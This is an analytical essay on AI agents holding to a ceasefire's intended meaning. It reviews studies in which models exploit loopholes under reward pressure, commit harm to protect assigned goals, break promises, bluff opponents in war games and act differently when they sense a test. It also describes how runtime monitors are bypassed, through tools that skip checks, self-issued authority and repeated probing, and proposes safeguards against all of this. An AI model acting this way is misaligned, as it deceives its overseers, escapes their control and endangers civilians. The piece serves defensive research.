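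Training accounts for only a small part of the headline figure. The researchers also had the untrained model write the same number of plans without learning from them. It recovered 53.75% of the historical loopholes, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. In the fictional worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, at about 61% against 52%. The model already had much of the ability before training, and repeatedly asking it for a high-scoring plan was enough to elicit it. An army that doesn't reward its agent for completed missions could therefore still get loopholes if the agent searches through enough plans.

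The model may also have read about some of these loopholes, since real regulators and newspapers had documented them. Although it was not instructed to seek loopholes, its reward encouraged it to find them. A plan received no reward if it broke one of the added rules, and the highest reward if it followed them and beat the previous best score. This favored plans that obeyed the letter of those rules while getting more out of the system. Military developers could easily write such a reward by accident, for example by counting every threat that an agent removes without breaking a written restriction.

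The results also depend heavily on Gemini-3-flash, which both ran the simulation and judged whether each strategy matched a historical fix. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled cases, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may give too much credit to broad plans. That concern applies to a plan that touches on nine restrictions.

Asking the trained model about its own plans would have caught only some of its loopholes, because it flagged just 37% of them as exploitative. Models often refused when the researchers directly asked for loopholes, but hardly ever when the researchers asked for a high score that required the same work.

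### When the goal requires harm

A loophole lets an agent believe, or at least claim, that it is complying. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, without such a loophole. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, and in each one the model had to commit the harm or lose the goal.

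The researchers first had the model compare the goals with each other to produce a scale of importance, and then compare the harms to produce a scale of severity. Neither scale used information about the conflicts. Together, the two scales predicted about 56% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured harm in a held-out set of conflicts. Importance alone predicted 23%, and severity alone predicted 30%.

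The two effects were mostly additive, so a more important goal pushed the model towards harm by about the same amount whether the harm was mild or terrible. An agent behaves this way when it weighs every breach against its goal. If it instead ruled out grave harms, the goal's importance should affect its choices only when the harm was mild. If an armed agent were built like this model, a commander who described the town's defence as more urgent would make it more willing to break the truce, even though the truce and the evidence about the launcher had not changed.

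The two scales leave a lot unexplained, and how the researchers presented a conflict also had a large effect. Putting the same choice inside a fictional scenario made the model more likely to refuse. According to their fitted line, if the model would choose harm 99% of the time when asked a bare question, it would do so about 8% of the time when the same conflict was set in a story.

The response format also affected how often the model chose harm. It did so in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to issue the action as a command to a software tool. An armed agent acts through such commands, so operators who test one by asking what it would do may underestimate how often it will choose harm.

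In a simulated mailbox, the model chose harm less often when it had to discover more of the facts itself. It chose harm in 45.3% of runs when the relevant messages were open and the prompt spelled out the harmful option. The rate fell to 25.4% when the model had to infer which action would save the goal, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the messages.

In 84% of those last runs, the model neither did the harm nor refused it, because it never got as far as deciding. Among the runs that did reach a decision, roughly one in six was harmful, so the 2.8% rate is weak evidence of restraint. A more capable agent would reach a decision more often, and this experiment doesn't show which way it would then go. Similarly, an agent that causes no incidents during a month of trials at the river may simply have failed to find any launchers.

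### Simulated wars and broken promises

Military simulations come closer to a truce, but most test aggression rather than compliance with agreed terms. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and Llama-3.1. In every run, six copies of the same model played six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30.

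At least one country attacked a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 66.7% of the Llama runs, about a third of the GPT-4o runs and 16.7% of the Gemini runs. Across all three models, the chance of such an attack in a given turn rose from 2.5% in the first four turns to about 25% in the last five.

The experiment's set-up exaggerates these alarming figures. Half of the 30 available actions were air strikes, and five of those were strikes on civilians. With six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns, a run allows up to 252 actions, so players choosing at random would have attacked civilians about 40 times. Llama did so 3.5 times on average and Gemini 0.9 times. The models mostly avoided these targets, though even one deliberate strike on a hospital is a serious failure. The models are also several generations old by late 2026, and their instructions did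 not tell them to follow the law of war.

One of the 30 actions was a "Unilateral Ceasefire Window", in which a country pauses its offensive actions for a set period to see whether the enemy does the same. Drinkall left this action out of the analysis. The records could show whether a country that declared a pause kept to it, and how the enemy, played by copies of the same model, used the pause.

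*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) examined agreements more directly by having language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate openly and then submit secret orders. The researchers counted the promises each model broke over eight games. Models most often broke promises to support another player or to join an attack, and kept promises of non-aggression more reliably. This may be because a promise of support uses up a move, while a non-aggression pact only requires a player not to attack. By that reasoning, an agent might obey a ban on crossing a river more reliably than a duty to hand over maps or withdraw on schedule.

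*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) suggests a risk in truces with an end date. Four models played 320 games in which they could go to war or keep the peace. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. Letting the players communicate cut this to 42.5%. When they were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, all four models went to war in every game.

Game theorists would expect this. In the last round, players have no future cooperation to lose, so attacking looks attractive. Each player can foresee that and attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning works backwards to the start. Real governments often extend truces when they run out, as Israel and Lebanon did in April 2026, and the possibility of an extension gives both sides a reason to keep the truce. An agent told only the expiry date lacks that reason.

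In the nuclear-crisis games that Payne ran in 2026, results also depended heavily on whether there was a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game and a third of those with a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game but won 75% of those with a deadline, so the open-ended games alone would have made it look passive.

Payne's models could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. They also announced one intention and privately chose another without being prompted to deceive. Payne ran only 21 games, all of which rewarded winning, so they can't show how the same models would respond to an order from their own government to stop.

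Deception also occurred in Ricci's war game, in the only match that ended in an agreed peace. DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have 25 units of uranium and a working launch site. It had only 24 units, one too few to launch. Its opponent, GLM 5.2, treated the threat as real and accepted a draw. A truce between two AI agents could rest on a similar false claim, and might not last long after the deceived agent detected it.

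### From these experiments to an armed agent

Choi and colleagues tell a model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible, and when asked for some, it keeps them. Critics often object that the researchers in such experiments supply the bad motive. That is a good reason not to conclude that language models are greedy in general, but the objection is much weaker for a military agent, because an army would supply the motive too. An agent told to "prevent rocket fire" and then given three clauses of truce has the same kind of instructions as the model told to keep its rings and then asked for some.

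The low stakes are a bigger problem. Choi and colleagues chose harmless objects because asking for "some medical care" might trigger a model's safety training and change the result. An agent might be more careful when people's lives are at stake than when gold rings are, but it might also be less careful, because there are lives on both sides of the river. Few goals look more important than protecting a town, and the model that Jaipersaud and Creager tested became more willing to do harm as the goal became more important.

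A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. Choi and colleagues point to earlier work in which strong models detected that they were being evaluated and shifted their answers towards what seemed desirable. They conclude that asking a model directly about an ambiguity may give a different result from observing how it handles one. An agent might therefore give the stricter reading when its operators ask what the commanders meant, but act on the looser one.

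Safety training probably makes current models less likely to breach a ceasefire openly. It is less clear that it makes them less likely to exploit loopholes, since models seldom refused when Liu and colleagues presented the task as earning a high score. Armies also may not use the public versions of these models. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the company Scale AI adapted for military planning. Military buyers have a reason to want fewer refusals, since GPT-5.4 Pro refused about 18% of the military prompts in *WARBENCH*. Training a model to refuse less does not necessarily make it interpret a truce more loosely, but the developer would have to test the adapted model to find out, because results from the public version might not apply to it.

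A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could use a war game like Ricci's and start every match under a truce that bans "offensive operations" but keeps a right of self-defence. The software would carry out any order the models gave. In half of the matches, the models would have a goal that the truce obstructs, and in the rest, one that it doesn't. If the models made doubtful strikes in 40% of the matches with an obstructed goal and 20% of the others, about 80 matches of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. At Ricci's prices, all 160 matches would cost at most about $600.

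## Ways to hold an agent to the intended reading

The western operators can restrict their agent before they know which kind of misreading it is prone to. They could tell it which reading to use when in doubt, make it ask somebody, let its permissions expire, or put a separate program between its plans and its drones. They could also change how it plans or how its developers train it. Most of these measures would have stopped the strike on the half-assembled launcher. All of them have drawbacks, some of which would fall on the people in the town.

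### Less force when in doubt

The easiest measure to adopt is to have the agent default to the reading that permits less force when the terms are ambiguous. The agent lists the plausible readings, works out what each permits, and takes only actions that all of them allow. At twenty past midnight, the stricter reading of clause 2 rules out a strike on a launcher that the crew is still assembling. Under both readings, the agent may film the crew from the west bank, sound the town's sirens, and fire if a launch begins.

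The operators should list the plausible readings themselves before midnight, and let the agent add to the list but not delete from it. An agent that took seriously a strained argument, such as that even filming is "offensive", would do nothing at all, while a biased agent could dismiss the stricter reading as far-fetched.

Hesitation can get people killed, but a strike may lead to more expected deaths. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the crew will fire tonight. A rocket that gets through kills four people on average and has a 5% chance of ending the truce, and a renewed war would kill 400. Holding fire then leads to 0.3 × (4 + 0.05 × 400) = 7.2 expected deaths. A strike kills the crew of three and, if it also has a 5% chance of ending the truce, leads to 3 + 0.05 × 400 = 23 expected deaths. Even if the crew were certain to fire, holding back would lead to 24 expected deaths, about the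 same as striking.

The answer reverses if the eastern army would ignore the loss of one launcher. Striking would then lead to three expected deaths, and holding fire would still lead to 7.2. So the argument for restraint depends on how fragile the truce is, which an agent that sees only drone video can't judge well. People should set the default in advance, knowing that they may choose wrongly and that someone in the town may die as a result.

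A restrained agent may still fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous weapons, requires developers to minimise failures. It says this means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

A harder objection is that an enemy can exploit predictable restraint. If the eastern army learns that the agent never fires until a crew starts to launch, it can assemble 20 launchers in plain view and fire them together. An agent that can hit only four in time would fail to stop the other 16.

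Keeping the rule secret is a weak reply. The eastern army could discover the rule by wheeling out an empty launcher and watching what happened, and a truce is safer when both armies know what will draw fire. A better reply is that 20 launchers are new evidence. The agent can report them while the crews are still at work, and a commander can then authorise a strike, protest to the other side or send people to the shelters. This fails if the launchers stay hidden until the last minute. Interceptors could then shoot down some of the rockets in flight, and nobody would have to reinterpret clause 2 to use them. The American directive exempts many such defences from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, provided that an operator supervises them.

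### Asking a named person

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commanders intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator. Clarification applies the same idea to ambiguous orders. When two readings of an order lead to different actions, the agent holds fire and sends a question to a named officer, along with the raw video, both readings, what it would do under each, and the time left. Every copy of the agent then applies the officer's answer as a ruling.

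Ideally, both armies would accept the named officer, as in the Dayton agreement. The river truce has no such person, so the western army would have to name one of its own officers, and a deputy to take over while that officer sleeps.

If the agent's question goes unanswered, it keeps to the stricter reading, which still lets it fire at an attack in progress. Silence must never count as permission, because an agent that gained from striking would then have an incentive to ask when a reply was unlikely, such as at 3 a.m. or just before it expected jamming.

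An agent whose objective has biased its reading may see no ambiguity and so never ask. The operators can name acts that always require a question, however sure the agent is, such as the first strike of the day across the river. The agent could also slant the question, for instance by requesting permission "to defend the town from an imminent attack". A fixed form with the video attached leaves less room for slanting. An agent could also keep asking until someone agrees. If five duty officers each have an independent 20% chance of saying yes, an agent that asks them in turn has a 67% chance of getting permission. A refusal therefore has to bind the next shift too, unless the facts change.

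Many officers would object that people answer too slowly. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

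Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, accept that human involvement causes delay but argue that the delay allows more accurate judgement. This argument is weak when a rocket is in the air and may land within a minute, but much stronger when a launcher is only half assembled. Most decisions that must be made in seconds concern attacks already under way, and every reading of the river truce permits defence against those. Doubt about the terms tends to arise earlier, when there is still time to call someone.

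Annett and Giordano also say that AI systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent. This is too sweeping, since some of the models that Choi and colleagues tested identified the intended meaning but then acted on another one. An officer's ruling helps when a model does this, because it removes the other meaning.

Reusing rulings would also shorten the officer's queue. If three-quarters of the agent's 60 questions an hour repeat an earlier one, only 15 need a new ruling, and the officer can handle 20. The agent would then have to judge whether a new case matches an old ruling, and it could favor convenient matches too, so somebody should check a sample of them.

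### Permission that runs out

A stop order works only if the drone receives it. Operators can avoid this weakness by giving each permission to attack an expiry time that only a new signal from headquarters can extend. The drone checks its clock before every attack and flies home or lands if the permission has expired.

On the evening of the signing, the operators would set all offensive permissions to expire at midnight, or at the earlier midnight if the two banks are on different local times. The jammed drone that could have gone on hunting until 00:15 would then have stopped at midnight, because the jamming would have blocked any renewal of its permission. Permission also shouldn't return automatically when a truce is due to end, since the governments may have extended it.

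If a truce starts without warning, a drone that has lost its link could keep attacking until its permission expires, which could take up to half an hour with 30-minute permissions. Five-minute permissions cut that to five minutes, but an enemy could then disarm every drone during the war by jamming their links for six minutes. An army that expects heavy jamming will therefore want long permissions, which are the most dangerous kind when a truce starts suddenly.

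The operators could let only offensive permissions expire and leave a permanent right to fire in self-defence. That protects the town during jamming, but the drone must again judge what counts as self-defence, this time when it can't ask. Expiry determines only when a permission ends, and it fails if the drone's clock is wrong or a busy staff officer writes a script that renews every permission automatically.

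The American directive covers only weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms. A planning agent on a headquarters computer might fall outside it, even if the drones it directs are covered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days.

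### A monitor between the plan and the drone

A separate program can also test each action before it happens. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for simulated agents that plan casualty evacuations and military supply runs. The agent proposes an action, the monitor applies it to a copy of the simulated world, and the action goes ahead only if the result breaks no rule.

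The monitor checks places, times and the content of texts together, because individually permissible steps can add up to a violation. In one scenario, an agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition, and then sends the aircraft. A medical aircraft may not carry ammunition across the line under that marking.

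The researchers designed nine such sequences for each mission. Without a monitor, all nine succeeded. With one kind of check, 78% succeeded, and with the best pair of checks, a third did. With all three, one sequence in nine got past a monitor that blocked only definite violations, and none got past a stricter setting that also blocked suspected violations. The monitor blocked none of the harmless sequences and took about five millionths of a second per event.

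Kekatos and colleagues also measured how the monitor affected the mission. In 400 simulated evacuations, a simple planner that didn't know the rules broke them 77% of the time without the monitor and never with it. The share of casualty records that the planner delivered fell from 100% to 85%. It abandoned the rest because it couldn't reach a facility that it could lawfully use, so the monitor was working as intended. In a small trial with a language model, a planted malicious instruction led to a violation in six of 12 runs without the monitor and none of 12 with it. In runs with no malicious instruction, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 actions per run.

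The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, and a monitor tends to do well against attacks that its own designers thought of. The text check only looked for cue words on a list, so a paraphrase would defeat it. The researchers also found ways around the monitor. Three of the five tools that could put a record somewhere skipped the location check, so an agent could reach a forbidden result by using one of those three. The agent could also issue itself the authority that a rule required. The researchers fixed this by recording who had issued each authority and ignoring any that came from the agent.

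Those faults would matter at the river, where the monitor would have to cover every way of hitting the launcher, including a message asking a human gunner to do it. But a monitor with a memory could stop the agent from provoking eastern gun crews and then claiming self-defence, which a check on single actions can't do. It would need only one condition for this, that no drone may fire in its own defence within an hour of crossing the river on the agent's initiative.

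The rest of the truce is harder to translate.

| Term | Condition that a monitor can test | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "In the river zone" | The target lies inside a drawn boundary | The parties never drew one, so the operators must choose it |
| "At midnight" | The weapon would hit after 00:00 on a named clock | Little, once somebody names the clock |
| "Self-defence" | Two sensors have detected a launch in the past minute | It leaves out attacks by other means |
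| "Offensive operations" | The weapon would land east of the river | It also bans fire at a crew that is launching |

"Offensive" is hard to turn into a condition that a monitor can check because it depends on purpose. The same drone strike on the same launcher at the same minute can be defence or attack. A monitor's inputs are positions, times and labels, and any condition built from these will be stricter than the word in some cases and looser in others. Operators who choose a condition are therefore choosing how to interpret the term, and they should tell their commanders so.

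They can partly work around this by testing for a decision instead of a purpose. For example, the condition might be that the duty officer has confirmed, within the past two minutes, that a launch is under way. The monitor can verify that the confirmation exists and that the agent didn't write it, but not that the officer was right.

The agent may also search for forbidden actions that the monitor lets through. If the monitor wrongly passes 2% of forbidden actions at random, an agent that tries 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one. With a limit of three attempts, after which the agent should have to ask a person, the chance is about 6%. Adding a condition after each incident would help less than it seems, since the model that Liu and colleagues trained found loopholes after every patch.

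### Planning with both readings in mind

The monitor leaves the agent's own planning unchanged. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way to change it in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They noticed that designers write an objective with certain situations in mind, and that the objective can be badly wrong in others. In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target over grass and dirt and forgets that there might be lava. A robot that takes the reward literally has no reason to avoid the lava. Their robot instead treats the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted:

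P(goal | text) ∝ P(text | goal) × P(goal)

A goal is likely if it was plausible to begin with and a designer with that goal would have written this text for the situations they had in mind. A designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it could both have written the same reward for a world of grass and dirt, so the reward gives no evidence about lava. The robot therefore stays unsure and goes around it. In simple simulations, such robots entered the lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally.

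The river agent's operators wrote "prevent rocket fire" during the war. They would have written it whether they wanted the rockets stopped no matter what or only within the terms of any later truce, so the agent can't tell from it which they wanted. If it starts at 50% for each, it should stay there. But that evening the operators also typed in the three clauses. Suppose they would have done this 90% of the time if they cared about the truce and 10% if they didn't. The agent should then be 90% sure that they care.

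It still doesn't know what they meant by self-defence. Here are its choices, with invented values for how well each outcome would serve the operators:

| Action | If they meant the wide reading | If they meant the narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the launcher now | 10 | −20 |
| Watch, and fire only if a launch begins | 6 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

An agent that is 90% sure of the wide reading and chooses the option with the highest average score will strike, because striking averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 and watching the launcher scores 6. At 80% it would watch, because striking would average only 4. The choice changes at about 87%, so a small bias towards the convenient reading can lead the agent to strike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst of the likely goals. An agent following that rule compares the worst score for each option, −20, 6 and 0,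 and watches the launcher however confident it is in the wide reading.

This caution can also go too far. If the agent takes seriously a reading that makes even watching a grave breach, it has to do nothing under the worst-case rule, and the town loses its defence. The method also assumes that somebody had a definite goal and tried to express it, which isn't true of a deliberately vague clause.

Later researchers have mostly looked for ways to get more information from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Sören Mindermann and colleagues had the system choose questions for the designer about which of several possible objectives would be better. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ellis Ratner and colleagues let designers write a separate objective for each situation, then combined the objectives. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), by Jerry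 Zhi-Yang He and Anca Dragan, describes a system that looks for situations in which the written objective might fail and shows them to the designer before deployment. They tested it on a simplified driving task. All of this research dealt with numerical rewards for robots, and none of it involved interpreting a treaty.

He and Dragan's idea would work well in the river example. On the evening of the signing, the agent could invent 20 scenes, such as a half-built launcher, a truck that ignores a warning or a radar that switches on, and ask the commanders in which ones they would want it to fire. They could answer in half an hour, with nobody in danger. Asking in advance addresses the complaint that humans are too slow better than anything the commanders could do at twenty past midnight.

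### Written principles for models

Developers can also train a model on written principles. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that models must accept interruption and shutdown, stay within the scope people have authorised, and stop autonomous work when that authorisation expires. A model must fail a task it can't finish without breaking the rules, according to Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'*. It can't justify a breach by the goal it achieved.

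For an agent that knows it would be breaking the truce, this is the right rule. It removes the gain from the breach, because a mission that succeeds through a violation counts as a failure. It does less about convenient readings. The river agent could sincerely classify its strike as self-defence, conclude that it had broken no rule, and see no reason to fail the task. To reach that case, a principle has to say what to do about doubt, perhaps like this:

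> Follow the order as the people who gave it meant it. If you don't know what they meant, say so and use the stricter reading until they answer. If the mission fails because you did this, the failure does not count against you.

The last sentence is there because developers may otherwise go on rewarding completed missions, and training would then work against the principle.

Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its code of conduct, so nobody knows whether it works. The company is preparing tests of 15 behaviours. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes one scenario in which a model has to stop partway through a file transfer without undoing the finished part on its own initiative. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft also asked the public where the code's language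 is "too loose to evaluate". "Follow what they meant" would be a reasonable example, because testers could grade it only on cases where they already know what somebody meant.

Evidence from other companies suggests that written principles can change what models do. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the drop. The result is encouraging for the river case but is limited evidence, because hiding a breach is different from choosing a convenient reading of a rule. Howe and Carroll's models twisted written principles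 that conflicted with their earlier training, which suggests that the order of training matters.

The code may not apply to military buyers as written. It restricts help with weapons and violence, but Microsoft acknowledges that some national security organisations may need capabilities that ordinary settings don't offer. Help Net Security reports that no customer can override the human control requirements. A military agent might therefore stop when told to but still interpret a truce loosely.

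### A commander who wants the loophole

All these measures depend on people who may themselves prefer the convenient reading. The commander can rule that a half-built launcher is an imminent attack, renew the expired permissions and move the boundary in the monitor.

Operators can make the agent's reading harder to loosen than to tighten. Any officer could tighten it immediately, but loosening it would require the signature of someone with the authority to risk the truce, probably someone far senior to the officers at the river. The system would log each ruling with a name and time, and the unit that made the ruling couldn't edit the log.

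Such a record is a fairly weak safeguard by itself, because it deters a commander only if somebody is likely to read it and object. A government that wants the truce to fail won't object. The record would help a government that wants the truce to hold but has an impatient general. In that case the signature matters more, because the general has to ask for it before the strike.

An agent should refuse a plainly illegal order, as O'Keefe and colleagues argue, but it should not overrule its commanders when the reading of a term is disputed. If it could reject their reading because it preferred a stricter one, then after a change in its training it could also reject a strict reading because it preferred a looser one.

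American policy offers little help here. The 2023 directive tries to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines largely by what commanders and operators did not intend to hit. If the general meant the drone to destroy the launcher, the strike could break the truce and the rules of engagement without counting as an unintended engagement.
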